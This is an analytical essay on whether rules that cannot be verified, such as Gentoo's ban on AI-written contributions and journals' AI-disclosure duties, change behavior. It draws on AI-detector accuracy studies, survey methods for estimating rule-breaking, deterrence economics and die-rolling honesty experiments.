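# Whether Rules That Cannot Be Verified Change Behavior in AI Governance

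## What an unverifiable rule is

Many rules for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) concern conduct that nobody else can see. On April 14, 2024, the council of Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, unanimously forbade contributions made with the help of AI language tools (Górny, *AI policy approved*, 2024). Many academic journals require authors to declare whether they used AI to write a paper. Before an exam, students sign a pledge to work alone. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, may promise to reserve a share of its computing power for safety research.

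A rule is unverifiable if outsiders cannot reliably detect individual breaches without spending more time or money than they are willing to. The definition refers to outsiders because the person who breaks the rule usually knows it, and colleagues often do too. It refers to individual breaches because it is sometimes possible to learn that a fifth of a group broke a rule without learning who did. It includes the limit on time and money because some checks are possible but impractical. For example, a journal editor could sit beside every author for a month and watch, but no editor will. Long before AI, tax offices and universities faced the question of whether such rules change what people do.

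Whether a rule can be verified is a separate question from whether it is voluntary, vague or toothless, though people often dismiss unverifiable rules in those terms. Whether a rule is voluntary depends on who agreed to it. If a company volunteers to publish a safety report with every new model, anyone can check on release day whether it did. Gentoo's ban binds every contributor but is hard to check. A rule is vague when it is unclear what counts as a breach. People would still disagree about whether someone had broken the rule "Use AI responsibly" even if a camera had recorded every keystroke. Gentoo's ban clearly covers a program that a chatbot wrote but is less clear in borderline cases. In a forum thread that lyallp opened in 2024, *I saw a new article*, another user wondered whether the ban ruled out Google, since algorithms produce the search results.

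Some rules go unenforced even though anyone could check them. Suppose a journal requires every paper to include a statement about AI use. An editor can see in seconds whether the statement is there, so if the journal publishes papers without one, it lacks the will to enforce the rule. But the editor can't verify whether the statement is true, even if the journal is determined to enforce the rule.

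### Who checks, when, and at what cost

Verifiability comes in degrees. The usual measure is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a given breach and traces it to the person who committed it. Few rules have a detection probability of 0 or 1, and the probability for the same rule can differ greatly between observers.

Whether a rule can be verified depends greatly on who is checking. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It matched the ChatGPT histories that 408 workers volunteered to 712,930 submissions by those workers. The researchers who commissioned the studies approved 99.6% of the submissions on which a worker had used ChatGPT, almost the same rate as for the rest. In 60 of the paid cases, the study's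 instructions had forbidden AI, and the researchers approved all 60. They either missed the ChatGPT use or let it pass, but anyone with the chat logs could see it.

A rule that cannot be verified now may become verifiable later. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta was accused of having published an AI-written story, which went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whether AI had written the story, and was widely mocked for doing so. (The author was cleared.) Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that the magazine was only a few months early. On their test sample, a leading general-purpose model from 2024 could tell human from AI prose with 55% accuracy, compared with 75% for one from 2025 and 94% for the best of November 2026. Essays from 2024 are still on file, so a breach that was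 nearly undetectable at the time can become detectable two years later.

Running the check costs little. Desai and colleagues estimate the cost per 1,000 documents at $27 with one general-purpose model and $376 with Pangram, a leading commercial detector. Proving AI use after a document is flagged is harder. Igor Chirikov, who studies students' AI use at UC Berkeley, told Kapoor, a writer for the university, that teachers can spend a long time trying to prove a case, and that evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect.

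### Why origin is harder to check than quality

Gentoo's ban is a provenance rule, which is a rule about how something was made, regardless of its merits. It is also a contribution ban, which is an open-source project's rule against submitting AI-generated material. The journals' duty to declare is a disclosure rule, which permits AI but requires people to say they used it. Both rules depend on the same hidden fact, whether someone used AI.

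A maintainer, the person who reviews and accepts changes to an open-source project, can check the quality of submitted code by reading, running and testing it, and a second maintainer can repeat those checks. The code's origin is a past event that leaves at most some traces in the finished code, and sometimes none. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of human code paired with AI versions and found that some short, predictable pairs matched to the last character. No detector can tell the human and AI versions in those pairs apart, because the code is identical.

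There is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can work. Let A be the set of texts a detector flags, Q(A) the share of AI texts it flags (the catch rate), and P(A) the share of human texts it flags (the false-alarm rate). The gap Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance between AI and human writing, because that distance is defined as the largest gap any set of texts could produce. If the distance were 0.3, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could catch at most 31% of AI texts. The limit falls as models write more like people, and rises with the length of the text because small differences add up.

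A forum administrator in the Gentoo thread argued that reviewers should judge a submission's quality regardless of its source. The administrator granted that a blanket ban spares reviewers from reading poor AI output, and expected that once the output was no longer obviously poor, the ban would become hard to enforce "but also unnecessary". It would be unnecessary only if quality were the sole concern, and Gentoo also gave copyright and ethical reasons, which good code does not address.

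### How well detectors work

AI detectors got their bad reputation in 2023. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the best-known test, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell adds that the result need not hold for current systems, and for plain prose it clearly does not. In a study of 36,427 documents, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human documents, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the general-purpose models, which other companies make, match Pangram's results.

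AI writing is harder to detect when a person and a model share the work. The best models in the same study caught about 80% of human texts that AI had rewritten or polished, though that figure depends on what counts as AI writing, since some of the edits changed only 2% of the words. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model refine the prose of 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the refined versions, depending on the detector and the abstracts' date, and none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Software sold for disguising AI text cut the flag rate on AI rewrites to 4% or less. So a student who openly used AI to tidy some sentences could be more likely to be flagged than one who used such software to deceive. Karr and colleagues also stress that detectors respond to wording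 and cannot identify whose ideas a text contains, although Desai and colleagues report that the newest models have begun to assess that too.

AI-written code is even harder to detect, because the grammar of a programming language leaves less room for style. The best detector that Xu and colleagues built caught about 48% of files containing AI code when the false-alarm rate was held at 1%. It did well on files written entirely by a model but poorly where a model had filled a gap in an existing file, which is how many programmers use these tools. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 human files from before 2022. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of detectors on a collection of two million code samples and judged their performance "far below practical usability", especially when the programming language or type of software was new to the detector.

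Detectors also become outdated. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested two older code detectors on programs from seven AI tools, and both labeled almost everything AI, including human code. A general-purpose model, GPT-5-mini, did much better with no special training. The test used only 18 programming problems, so it is weak evidence about any particular detector. Nobody seems to have tested the newest general-purpose models on code at the scale Desai and colleagues used for prose, and the figures for code may soon be as dated as those from 2023.

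A rule against submitting prose written entirely by AI is no longer unverifiable in the way it was two years ago, at least when people make no effort to hide their use of AI. A rule like Gentoo's, which forbids any AI assistance with code, is still unverifiable.

Even a good score can be misread. Schnell gives the example of an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated". The number could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI's. None of these is the probability that the student is guilty, which depends on how many students use AI, something the detector cannot measure.

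Suppose that 1,000 people submit work and 200 of them used AI against the rules. A hypothetical detector catches 80% of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It catches 160 rule-breakers, misses 40, and flags 40 of the 800 honest people, so a fifth of the 200 people it flags are innocent. The table compares this detector with two that have real test scores, on the generous assumption that they would do as well on the same 1,000 people as they did in testing.

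| Detector | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Users caught | Users missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Code detector of Xu and colleagues | 48% | 1% | 96 | 104 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon on wholly AI-written text, from Desai and colleagues | 97% | 0.01% | 194 | 6 | fewer than 1 |

The hypothetical detector's accusations are far less reliable when breaches are rare. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in only 1% of Prolific submissions. At that rate, 10 of the 1,000 people would be users. The detector would catch 8 of them and flag about 50 honest people, so roughly six in every seven accusations would be false.

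### Counting breaches without naming anyone

In the first version of the example the detector flagged 200 people, and 200 people had used AI. It was wrong about 80 individuals, 40 in each direction, and right about the total. That was luck, but there is a way to get the total right without luck. If c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the true share of users, the share of people flagged is cp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

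p = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

With the numbers above, (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is correct. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a much more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. It measures how often its detectors raise false alarms using pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and how often they miss AI text using texts of known origin. It estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

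The catch rate of an AI detector is hard to measure. False alarms are easy to count on old documents, but misses are not, because nobody knows which of the unflagged recent documents came from AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses essays from before ChatGPT to measure the false-alarm rate, but has to rely on other people's tests for the miss rate.

Word counts can show roughly how much of a collection of documents is AI-written without classifying any single document. Language models overuse certain words, so a collection that mixes human and AI writing will contain those words at a rate somewhere between the two. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human documents and 5% of AI documents. If it appears in 2% of a new batch, about a quarter of the batch is AI-written, since 2 is a quarter of the way from 1 to 5. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large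 Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) does this with the whole vocabulary at once. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) applies a similar method to groups of journal papers and checks it against a second word-based method, with almost perfect agreement (a correlation of 0.979). This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both methods depend on the same signal.

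A comparison with control words is more useful. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) takes several groups of words that models overuse, projects each group's 2022 count to 2024 at the fastest yearly growth of the preceding years, and compares the projection with the actual count. The actual count exceeded the projection by 5.9% to 11.2% of that year's papers, depending on the group. For red, blue and yellow, which models are not expected to overuse, the excess was 0.6%.

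Such counts cannot show why a number changed. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 model-favored words through 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites, many of which had announced rules against AI-generated answers. By the spring of 2023, the words were about 14% above their earlier trend, while the highest of 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words reached about 7%. The rise was large on sites where people seldom edited their answers and absent where they edited a lot. Liu could not tell whether people on the heavily edited sites used AI less or whether their editing changed what the word count detected. Liu also could not determine the rules' effect, because no site was known to lack one. Measuring a rule's effect, rather than how often people break it, requires a comparison with people under no rule.

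An authority that can check a few cases thoroughly has a more direct method, the random deep audit. It picks cases at random, investigates each until it is clear whether the rule was broken, and uses the results to estimate the overall rate of violations. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen submissions break the rule, the rate among all 1,000 is about 20%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The selection must be random because auditing only suspicious cases would reveal little about the rest. The audit also needs a record of what happened, which for AI use is usually the chat log.

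The Prolific study is close to such an audit, except that it used volunteers instead of a random sample. Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. A single figure can mislead here, because someone could cite the 68% to argue that workers ignored the rule against AI, or the 1% to argue that the rule worked. The donated histories covered only ChatGPT, and most donors also used other AI services, so the true rates may be higher.

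The remaining option is to ask people in a way that makes honesty safe. In a list experiment, one random group sees three harmless statements and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I used AI to cheat". Everybody reports only how many are true. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.7, about 20% of people have cheated, and no individual has admitted it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese students this way as by direct questions. Sehgal and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11% admitted AI use, and the list experiment gave 14%, a difference that chance could explain. Their question covered any use of AI, permitted or not, so respondents had less to hide.

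Still, 14% is oddly low compared with the 68% in the chat logs. The logs came from people who used ChatGPT every week. About 63% of the survey respondents also used it that often, and if they resembled the people who donated their logs, the survey should have found a figure above 40%. Perhaps some respondents had forgotten asking a chatbot a single question two years earlier, or did not think it counted. Keeping answers secret removes the fear of answering honestly, but it doesn't help people remember what they did or understand the rule. Chirikov makes a related point about a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 American students, who could report only what they recognized as cheating. That survey used an indirect method and found that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it.

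Randomized response, which the statistician S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to keep each person's true answer private. In a common version, people who are asked whether they broke a rule each toss a coin in private. Those who get tails say yes regardless of the truth, and those who get heads answer truthfully. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of them said yes because they got tails. The other 100 were among the 500 who got heads, so about 20% of people broke the rule. In general, the true share is twice the share of yes answers, minus one: 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. Nobody is incriminated by saying yes, because about two of every three people who say it didn't break the rule.

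The protection makes the survey less precise, because half the answers carry no information. This survey would need six times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also relies on innocent people saying yes when the coin lands tails, and some refuse. If 50 of the 500 people who got tails said no out of pride, there would be 550 yes answers instead of 600, and the estimate would drop from 20% to 10%.

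## The argument that a rule without detection changes nothing

The usual case against unverifiable rules comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treats an offense as a choice that people make if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He applies this reasoning to tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it extends easily to rules that are not laws.

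In the simplest version of the argument, a person gains b from breaking a rule, is detected with probability p, and receives a penalty F if detected. The expected penalty is pF, the average penalty per breach over many breaches. The person breaks the rule when b is greater than pF.

Suppose a freelance programmer could save $100 worth of time by letting a chatbot write a patch for a project that forbids it, but would lose $1,000 of work if caught. The table shows what the programmer does at different detection probabilities, and how large the penalty would have to be to cancel the gain.

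| Detection probability | Expected penalty | What the programmer does | Penalty that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $200 | Keeps the rule | $500 |
| 0.05 | $50 | Breaks it | $2,000 |
| 0.001 | $1 | Breaks it | $100,000 |
| 0 | $0 | Breaks it | None is large enough |

The last column is b divided by p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. At p = 0, no penalty deters, because the expected penalty is always zero.

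Becker argued that because catching people costs money, a government could save money by cutting p almost to zero and raising the penalty F until pF returned to its original value, provided offenders care only about the average outcome. This works only if some chance of detection remains and penalties can keep growing. A university can do little more than expel a student, and an open-source project can do little more than close a contributor's account. In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. This matters for AI detectors because everyone they wrongly flag would face the larger penalty too.

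Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to taxes in 1972. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, and the authority takes 60% of any hidden income it finds. Declaring a dollar costs the taxpayer 30 cents for certain, while hiding it costs 60 cents with probability p, so hiding it pays on average whenever p is below one half. A taxpayer who fears risk will hide less, but will still hide something, because the first hidden dollar puts very little at risk. The model therefore predicts that if audits reach fewer than half of taxpayers, everyone will cheat a little. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, starts from this model and considers other assumptions about what taxpayers want, partly to explain why a person does or does not evade tax at all. The model has been influential, but Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) noted in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* that there was still no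 direct evidence that firms respond to audits by weighing costs and benefits in this way.

For unverifiable rules, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People weigh only material gains and losses.
2. The only material loss from a breach is the expected penalty.
3. For unverifiable rules, the detection probability is close to zero.
4. Therefore unverifiable rules do not change what people do.

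Strictly, the conclusion follows only if p is exactly zero. If p is 0.001 and the penalty is $1,000, the rule still deters anyone who would gain less than $1 by breaking it. This exception matters little, because the rule stops only breaches that were hardly worth committing. The serious objections are to the argument's premises.

### What people think a breach will cost

In the simple model, certainty and severity are interchangeable. A 20% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000 both cost $200 on average. Research on crime suggests that people do not treat them alike. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of that research, concludes that the chance of apprehension deters far more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offenders face the much harsher adult courts from their 18th birthday, yet a careful study of individual crime records found almost no drop in offending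 at that age. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, though the same study estimated that the prison costs far outweighed the benefit. Much milder threats can work when they are nearly certain. In a randomized trial, the imminent prospect of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines.

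Becker's explanation of this pattern is that offenders like risk. His full formula for the value of an offense is

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offense, f is the penalty and U measures how much the person values each outcome. If U rises ever more steeply with income, the person enjoys a gamble, and a small chance of a large penalty deters them less than a large chance of a small one. Nagin points instead to informal costs, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing. An arrest can bring these on whatever the sentence turns out to be. On either account, an authority that cannot detect breaches will struggle to make up for it with threats.

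Informal penalties weaken premise 2, because the people who impose them are not always the people who enforce the rule. A colleague who watches the programmer paste in a chatbot's code may be unable to prove anything to the project, but can still think less of the programmer or stop recommending them for work. Suppose a colleague has a 30% chance of noticing, and losing that colleague's good opinion would cost the programmer $400. The expected loss is $120, which exceeds the $100 gain even if the project never finds out. The $400 loss depends on colleagues disapproving, so it disappears if they all use chatbots too.

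People's beliefs about the probability of detection also differ from the actual probability, and only the beliefs can influence their decisions. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties and asked how certain, severe and swift they thought punishment was for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with the counties' actual records. Of 20 estimates of the relationship between perceived and actual punishment, 17 were indistinguishable from zero, two had the expected sign and one had the opposite sign.

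*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes two camps of criminologists, one that takes such results as a challenge to deterrence theory and another that considers them misleading and uninformative. Most people have no reason to know how often the police in their county solve burglaries, whereas a student who writes an essay every week may judge the risk of AI detection much better. But if perceived risk does not depend on actual risk, it can also stay well above zero when actual risk is zero. A rule that nobody can check could then deter people as long as they believed somebody could check it.

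How long that lasts depends on how people learn. Lochner (2001), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Individual Perceptions*, models people who start with a guess about the risk of arrest and revise it only through their own experience. With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $1,000, the break-even risk is 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 15% keeps the rule and so never learns anything that would change that estimate, even if the true risk is zero. Lochner calls law-abiding behavior an "absorbing state", one that people never leave once they enter it. Someone who puts the risk at 8% breaks the rule and lowers the guess each time they go unpunished. If the initial guess was as firm as one based on ten earlier cases, one unpunished breach lowers it to about 7.3%, and ten lower it to 4%.

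So people who overestimate the risk stay honest, and people who test the rule become bolder. Lochner's model leaves out conversation, but students and programmers talk to each other. Once someone who puts the risk at 8% tells someone who puts it at 15% that nothing happened, the second person's estimate starts to fall too. Misplaced fear of detection can probably sustain an unverifiable rule for a while, but it seems unlikely to sustain one permanently, especially in a group whose members share their experiences.

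### The chance of exposure years later

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less, according to an account that Nagin cites. Nagin's explanation is that controlling street crime depends heavily on visible police. Another possible reason is that fraud leaves records, and a fraudster might have expected the police to return one day and find them.

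Premise 3 is plausible if p means the chance that somebody notices a breach when it happens. But a breach can also be discovered later, when an insider talks, a document leaks, a court orders a company to hand over its files, or someone runs a newer detector on an old text. A rule-breaker who thinks ahead has to include the chance of later discovery in p.

The chance that an insider talks can be put into a formula. Let q be the chance that any one insider reveals the breach in a given year. The chance that this person stays silent for the year is 1 − q. If there are k insiders and the secret has to last t years, it survives only if every insider stays silent in every year. That means k × t silences in a row, with a probability of (1 − q) multiplied by itself kt times. The chance of exposure is whatever remains:

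1 − (1 − q)^(kt).

If q = 1%, the chance of exposure over three years is about 3% for one person (1 − 0.99³) and about 78% for an organization with 50 insiders (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). With the gain and penalty from the table, a breach is no longer worthwhile once the risk reaches 10%, so the lone person breaks the rule and the organization keeps it. Four insiders are enough to raise the risk above 10%, to about 11%.

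The 1% is an illustration, and real rates may be much lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimates q from three secrets that insiders exposed, using a slightly different formula that gives almost the same results when leaks are rare. The first secret was the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for some 25 years. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes estimates q at about four in a million per person per year for the surveillance program and Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI. At these rates, 50 insiders would have between a 0.06% and a 3.6% chance of exposure over three years, compared with 78% at the 1% rate.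 At the lowest rate, more than 1,200 people could keep a secret for ten years with at most a 5% risk of exposure.

Grimes intended these rates as lower bounds, and they are probably far too low for a small group in which everyone knows the secret. The surveillance estimate counts all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, though most of them probably knew nothing about the program. The FBI estimate uses 500 forensic staff, because the disclosures concerned the whole department. Replacing the 500 with the 28 analysts who compared hair samples raises q to about 0.4%, and the three-year risk for 50 insiders to 48%. Grimes also acknowledges a bias in the other direction, since all three secrets came out and nobody can estimate a leak rate from the ones that never did. These cases leave such a wide range of possible rates that the formula cannot settle whether a particular organization should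 fear exposure, though it does show that the answer depends on the number of insiders, how likely each is to leak, and how long the secret must be kept.

It also assumes that the silences are independent, because multiplying their probabilities is correct only if one insider's silence has no bearing on another's, or on the same person's the following year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses Grimes's model, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a person who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to talk tomorrow as someone who learned the secret this morning.

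Colleagues are rarely independent in this sense. They may have signed the same confidentiality agreement, own stock in the same company and agree on whether the breach was justified. Suppose there is an even chance that a group of 50 is completely loyal, with q = 0, and an even chance that it is discontented, with q = 2%. The average q is still 1%, but the chance of exposure over three years falls from 78% to about 48%. In the extreme case, where all 50 people would either talk together or stay silent together, the chance falls back to 3%, the same as for one person.

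Each insider may also be less likely to speak in a larger group, if everyone waits for someone else to do it. If q shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the group, adding insiders does not raise the risk. Insiders can also make each other more likely to speak. For example, an engineer who resigns in protest without giving a reason may prompt a colleague to speak. Policy also affects q, since laws can protect or punish people who talk.

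A leak may not amount to detection, because the insider may have no documents and the organization may deny everything. If outsiders believed only half of such reports, 78% would become 39%. The penalty may also matter less by the time it arrives, because the student has graduated or the executive has moved on. Organizations can lower the risk of a leak by telling fewer people. Grimes suspects that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people are involved, rather than because they are unusually discreet.

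Some breaches are harder than others to keep to a few people. A student can use a chatbot alone in a bedroom, and a volunteer can use one just as privately to write a patch for Gentoo. If a company promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and used it for something else, many people would be involved in allocating the machines and running the jobs, or would notice what was missing. Premise 3 is therefore much more likely to hold for individuals than for organizations, even when outsiders can see equally little.

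### The claim that only material losses count

Becker's model does not include Premise 1, though it is often attributed to him. In the formula above, Y is the offender's income from the offense, "monetary plus psychic". Shame at breaking a rule lowers Y, and may lower it enough that a person keeps the rule even when p is zero. Becker also lets the number of offenses depend on a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and remarks that education might make people more law-abiding. Only the simplified version, which measures the gain in dollars, leaves these influences out.

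Putting it back requires one more term. Let c be the lying cost, the discomfort or loss of self-respect that a person suffers from lying even if nobody finds out. The person now breaks the rule when

b > pF + c.

At p = 0 the penalty still drops out, but c remains. The programmer who would save $100 by breaking the rule follows it if lying about it feels worse than losing $100. If people differ in c, those with a c above $100 comply and the rest do not. More people should therefore comply when the temptation is smaller, whereas under premise 1 nobody complies at p = 0, however small the temptation.

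A rule changes behavior only if it gives people a reason to comply that they didn't already have. Someone who already thought it shameful to submit a chatbot's code would have refrained without a ban. The ban matters to people who had no such scruple but dislike breaking a rule they have accepted or giving a false answer when asked. A duty to declare AI use relies on the reluctance to lie, because it makes failing to mention AI use a lie.

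This objection alone does not refute the argument, because a model with an unmeasured c can fit any result. Compliance can be explained by a high c and cheating by a low one. The objection has force only if someone can measure lying costs separately and show that they are common and large enough to outweigh the gains at stake.

Even without that evidence, the argument holds for people who act alone, leave no trace, know it and care only about material outcomes. An unverifiable rule gives them no reason to behave differently, and raising the penalty will not help. If such a rule does change what people do in private, they must either be wrong about the risk or care about something besides material outcomes. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the risk. They can ask people about a fact that only the person answering can see, pay more for one answer than for another, and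 count how many give the better-paid answer.

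## Why people tell the truth when no one can catch a lie

Between 2004 and 2007, hundreds of students in Zurich rolled a die in private and entered the result on a computer. A roll of one to five paid that many Swiss francs (about 80 US cents each), and a six paid nothing. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi 2013, first circulated in 2008) reports the experiment, which was designed so that nobody could catch a liar. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions invited students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll. The experimenters also stayed out of the room.

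The lying can be detected only in the totals. A fair die lands on each number one time in six (16.7%), but 35% of the 389 first-time participants in the basic version claimed the full five francs. Out of every 100 students, about 17 would have rolled a five. Since 35 claimed one, about 18 of the other 83, or 22%, lied. This is the same correction used for an imperfect AI detector, with honest fives treated as false alarms: (0.35 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.22. The estimate assumes that nobody who rolled a five claimed less.

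A six paid nothing, and 6.4% of the students reported rolling one. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, about 39% of those who rolled a six told the truth. Others lied but claimed less than they could have, since 27% of the students claimed four francs.

| Francs claimed | If everyone were honest | First-time participants | The 111 who took part again | Free choice, no die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
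| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% | 85.3% |

The last column gives a comparison with people under no rule, which most studies of rules lack. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose any amount between zero and five francs, and 29 took all five. So an instruction that nobody could check cut the share taking the full amount from 85% to 35%. The free-choice group was small, and five of its members took less than the full amount, which suggests that some of the restraint in the main experiment came from not wanting to look greedy.

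Fear of exposure does not seem to explain the remaining honesty. In one version, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the sealed envelope with the remaining coins into a box by the door, so the experimenters could not learn how much each student had claimed. About 33% took all five coins, compared with 29% of students who left their envelopes on their desks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

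If people weighed only material gains and losses, as the argument against unverifiable rules assumes, everyone would have claimed five francs. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. They scored each experiment from 0, if people earned what honest reporting would have paid, to 1, if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people took about a quarter of the possible gain from lying. The Zurich students were less honest, with a score of about 0.41. They claimed 3.52 francs on average, compared with 2.50 if everyone had been honest and 5 if everyone had claimed the maximum.

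The score is an average over people who behave very differently, so it does not mean that each person takes a quarter. It does seem to reflect behavior outside the experiments. Abeler and colleagues cite studies in which people who claimed more in such games were also more likely to dodge transit fares or misbehave at school.

### Being honest and seeming honest

A lying cost explains why some people tell the truth. It does not easily explain why someone who has decided to lie would claim four francs instead of five. Abeler and colleagues add a second cost, that of being thought a liar. An audience that cannot catch anyone can still be suspicious, and it has more reason to suspect people who make the best-paid claim. In plain notation, the value of a report is

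payoff − c − w × L,

where c is the lying cost, which applies only if the report is false, L is the share of liars among the people who make that report, and w is how much the person minds the suspicion. Honest people who roll the best number suffer the suspicion too.

Abeler and colleagues use an example to show that this can reproduce the pooled results. They take a die that pays one to six units, set c at 3, and let w vary evenly across people from 0 to 12. In the resulting equilibrium, about 37% of people who report a six are lying, as are 15% of those who report a five and none of those who report a lower number. The table shows the choices of three people who each rolled a one.

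| How much the person minds suspicion (w) | Value of the truth | Value of claiming five | Value of claiming six | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.70 | 2.26 | Claims six |
| 5.5 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 | Claims five |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.70 | Tells the truth |

The model predicts that 27% of people will report a six, 20% a five and 7% a one, which is close to what people did. Abeler and colleagues chose the model's values to fit the data, so the match shows only that the model's two reasons not to lie are enough to produce the pattern. Their new experiments, which tested rival explanations with more than 1,600 people, are better evidence.

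A dislike of lying does not fully explain why people tell the truth, because how much they lie also depends on how believable the lie is and whether the truth is recorded. Participants drew a chip from an envelope and received £4 or £10 depending on what they said it was. When only 10% of the chips were worth £10, an estimated 39% of the people who drew the low chip claimed the high one, compared with 67% when 60% of the chips were worth £10. People also overstated their draws less when a computer recorded them, even though the experimenters could not connect the record to a name.

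Another explanation is that people care only about their reputation for honesty. Such models often predict that everyone will make the same report, which never happened in the pooled data. A third explanation is that people lie because they think others do. Abeler and colleagues led one group to expect far more high claims than another group did (62% against 41%), but the first group was no more likely to make them. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 15 percentage points, but the models based on conformity also failed other tests. Only two models passed, and both assume that people want to be honest and also want to seem honest.

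The experiment with the chips suggests that people may be more willing to lie under some rules about AI. Most people can often truthfully say "I did not use AI", so a false denial is plausible. On Prolific, where Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in about 1% of submissions, denying it would arouse almost no suspicion. If the model is right, little besides an aversion to lying would stop a user there from doing so.

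### Obeying a rule without having to lie

A contributor can break Gentoo's ban without lying, by submitting a chatbot's code and saying nothing about where it came from. So whether people obey a rule when no one asks them about it is a separate question from whether they tell the truth.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, studied rule-following in experiments with 14,034 people, most of them American online workers. Participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finish line. They started with $1 and lost 5 cents every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds, and that moving on sooner would earn them more. In the basic version, jumping the light carried no penalty and harmed nobody.

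Even so, 70% of participants waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost, 58% waited. The result did not depend on the familiar image of a traffic light, since 60% also obeyed when the rule was to wait in a gray area until a cross disappeared. Waiting meant giving up about half of the possible earnings, which were well under a dollar.

Some of this obedience depended on what people expected of others. The share who said they would wait rose from 36% if fewer than a fifth of participants obeyed to 60% if more than four-fifths did. About 23% would wait whatever others did or thought, which Gächter and colleagues treat as a lower bound on respect for the rule itself. They estimate that about another 30% obey only if enough others do.

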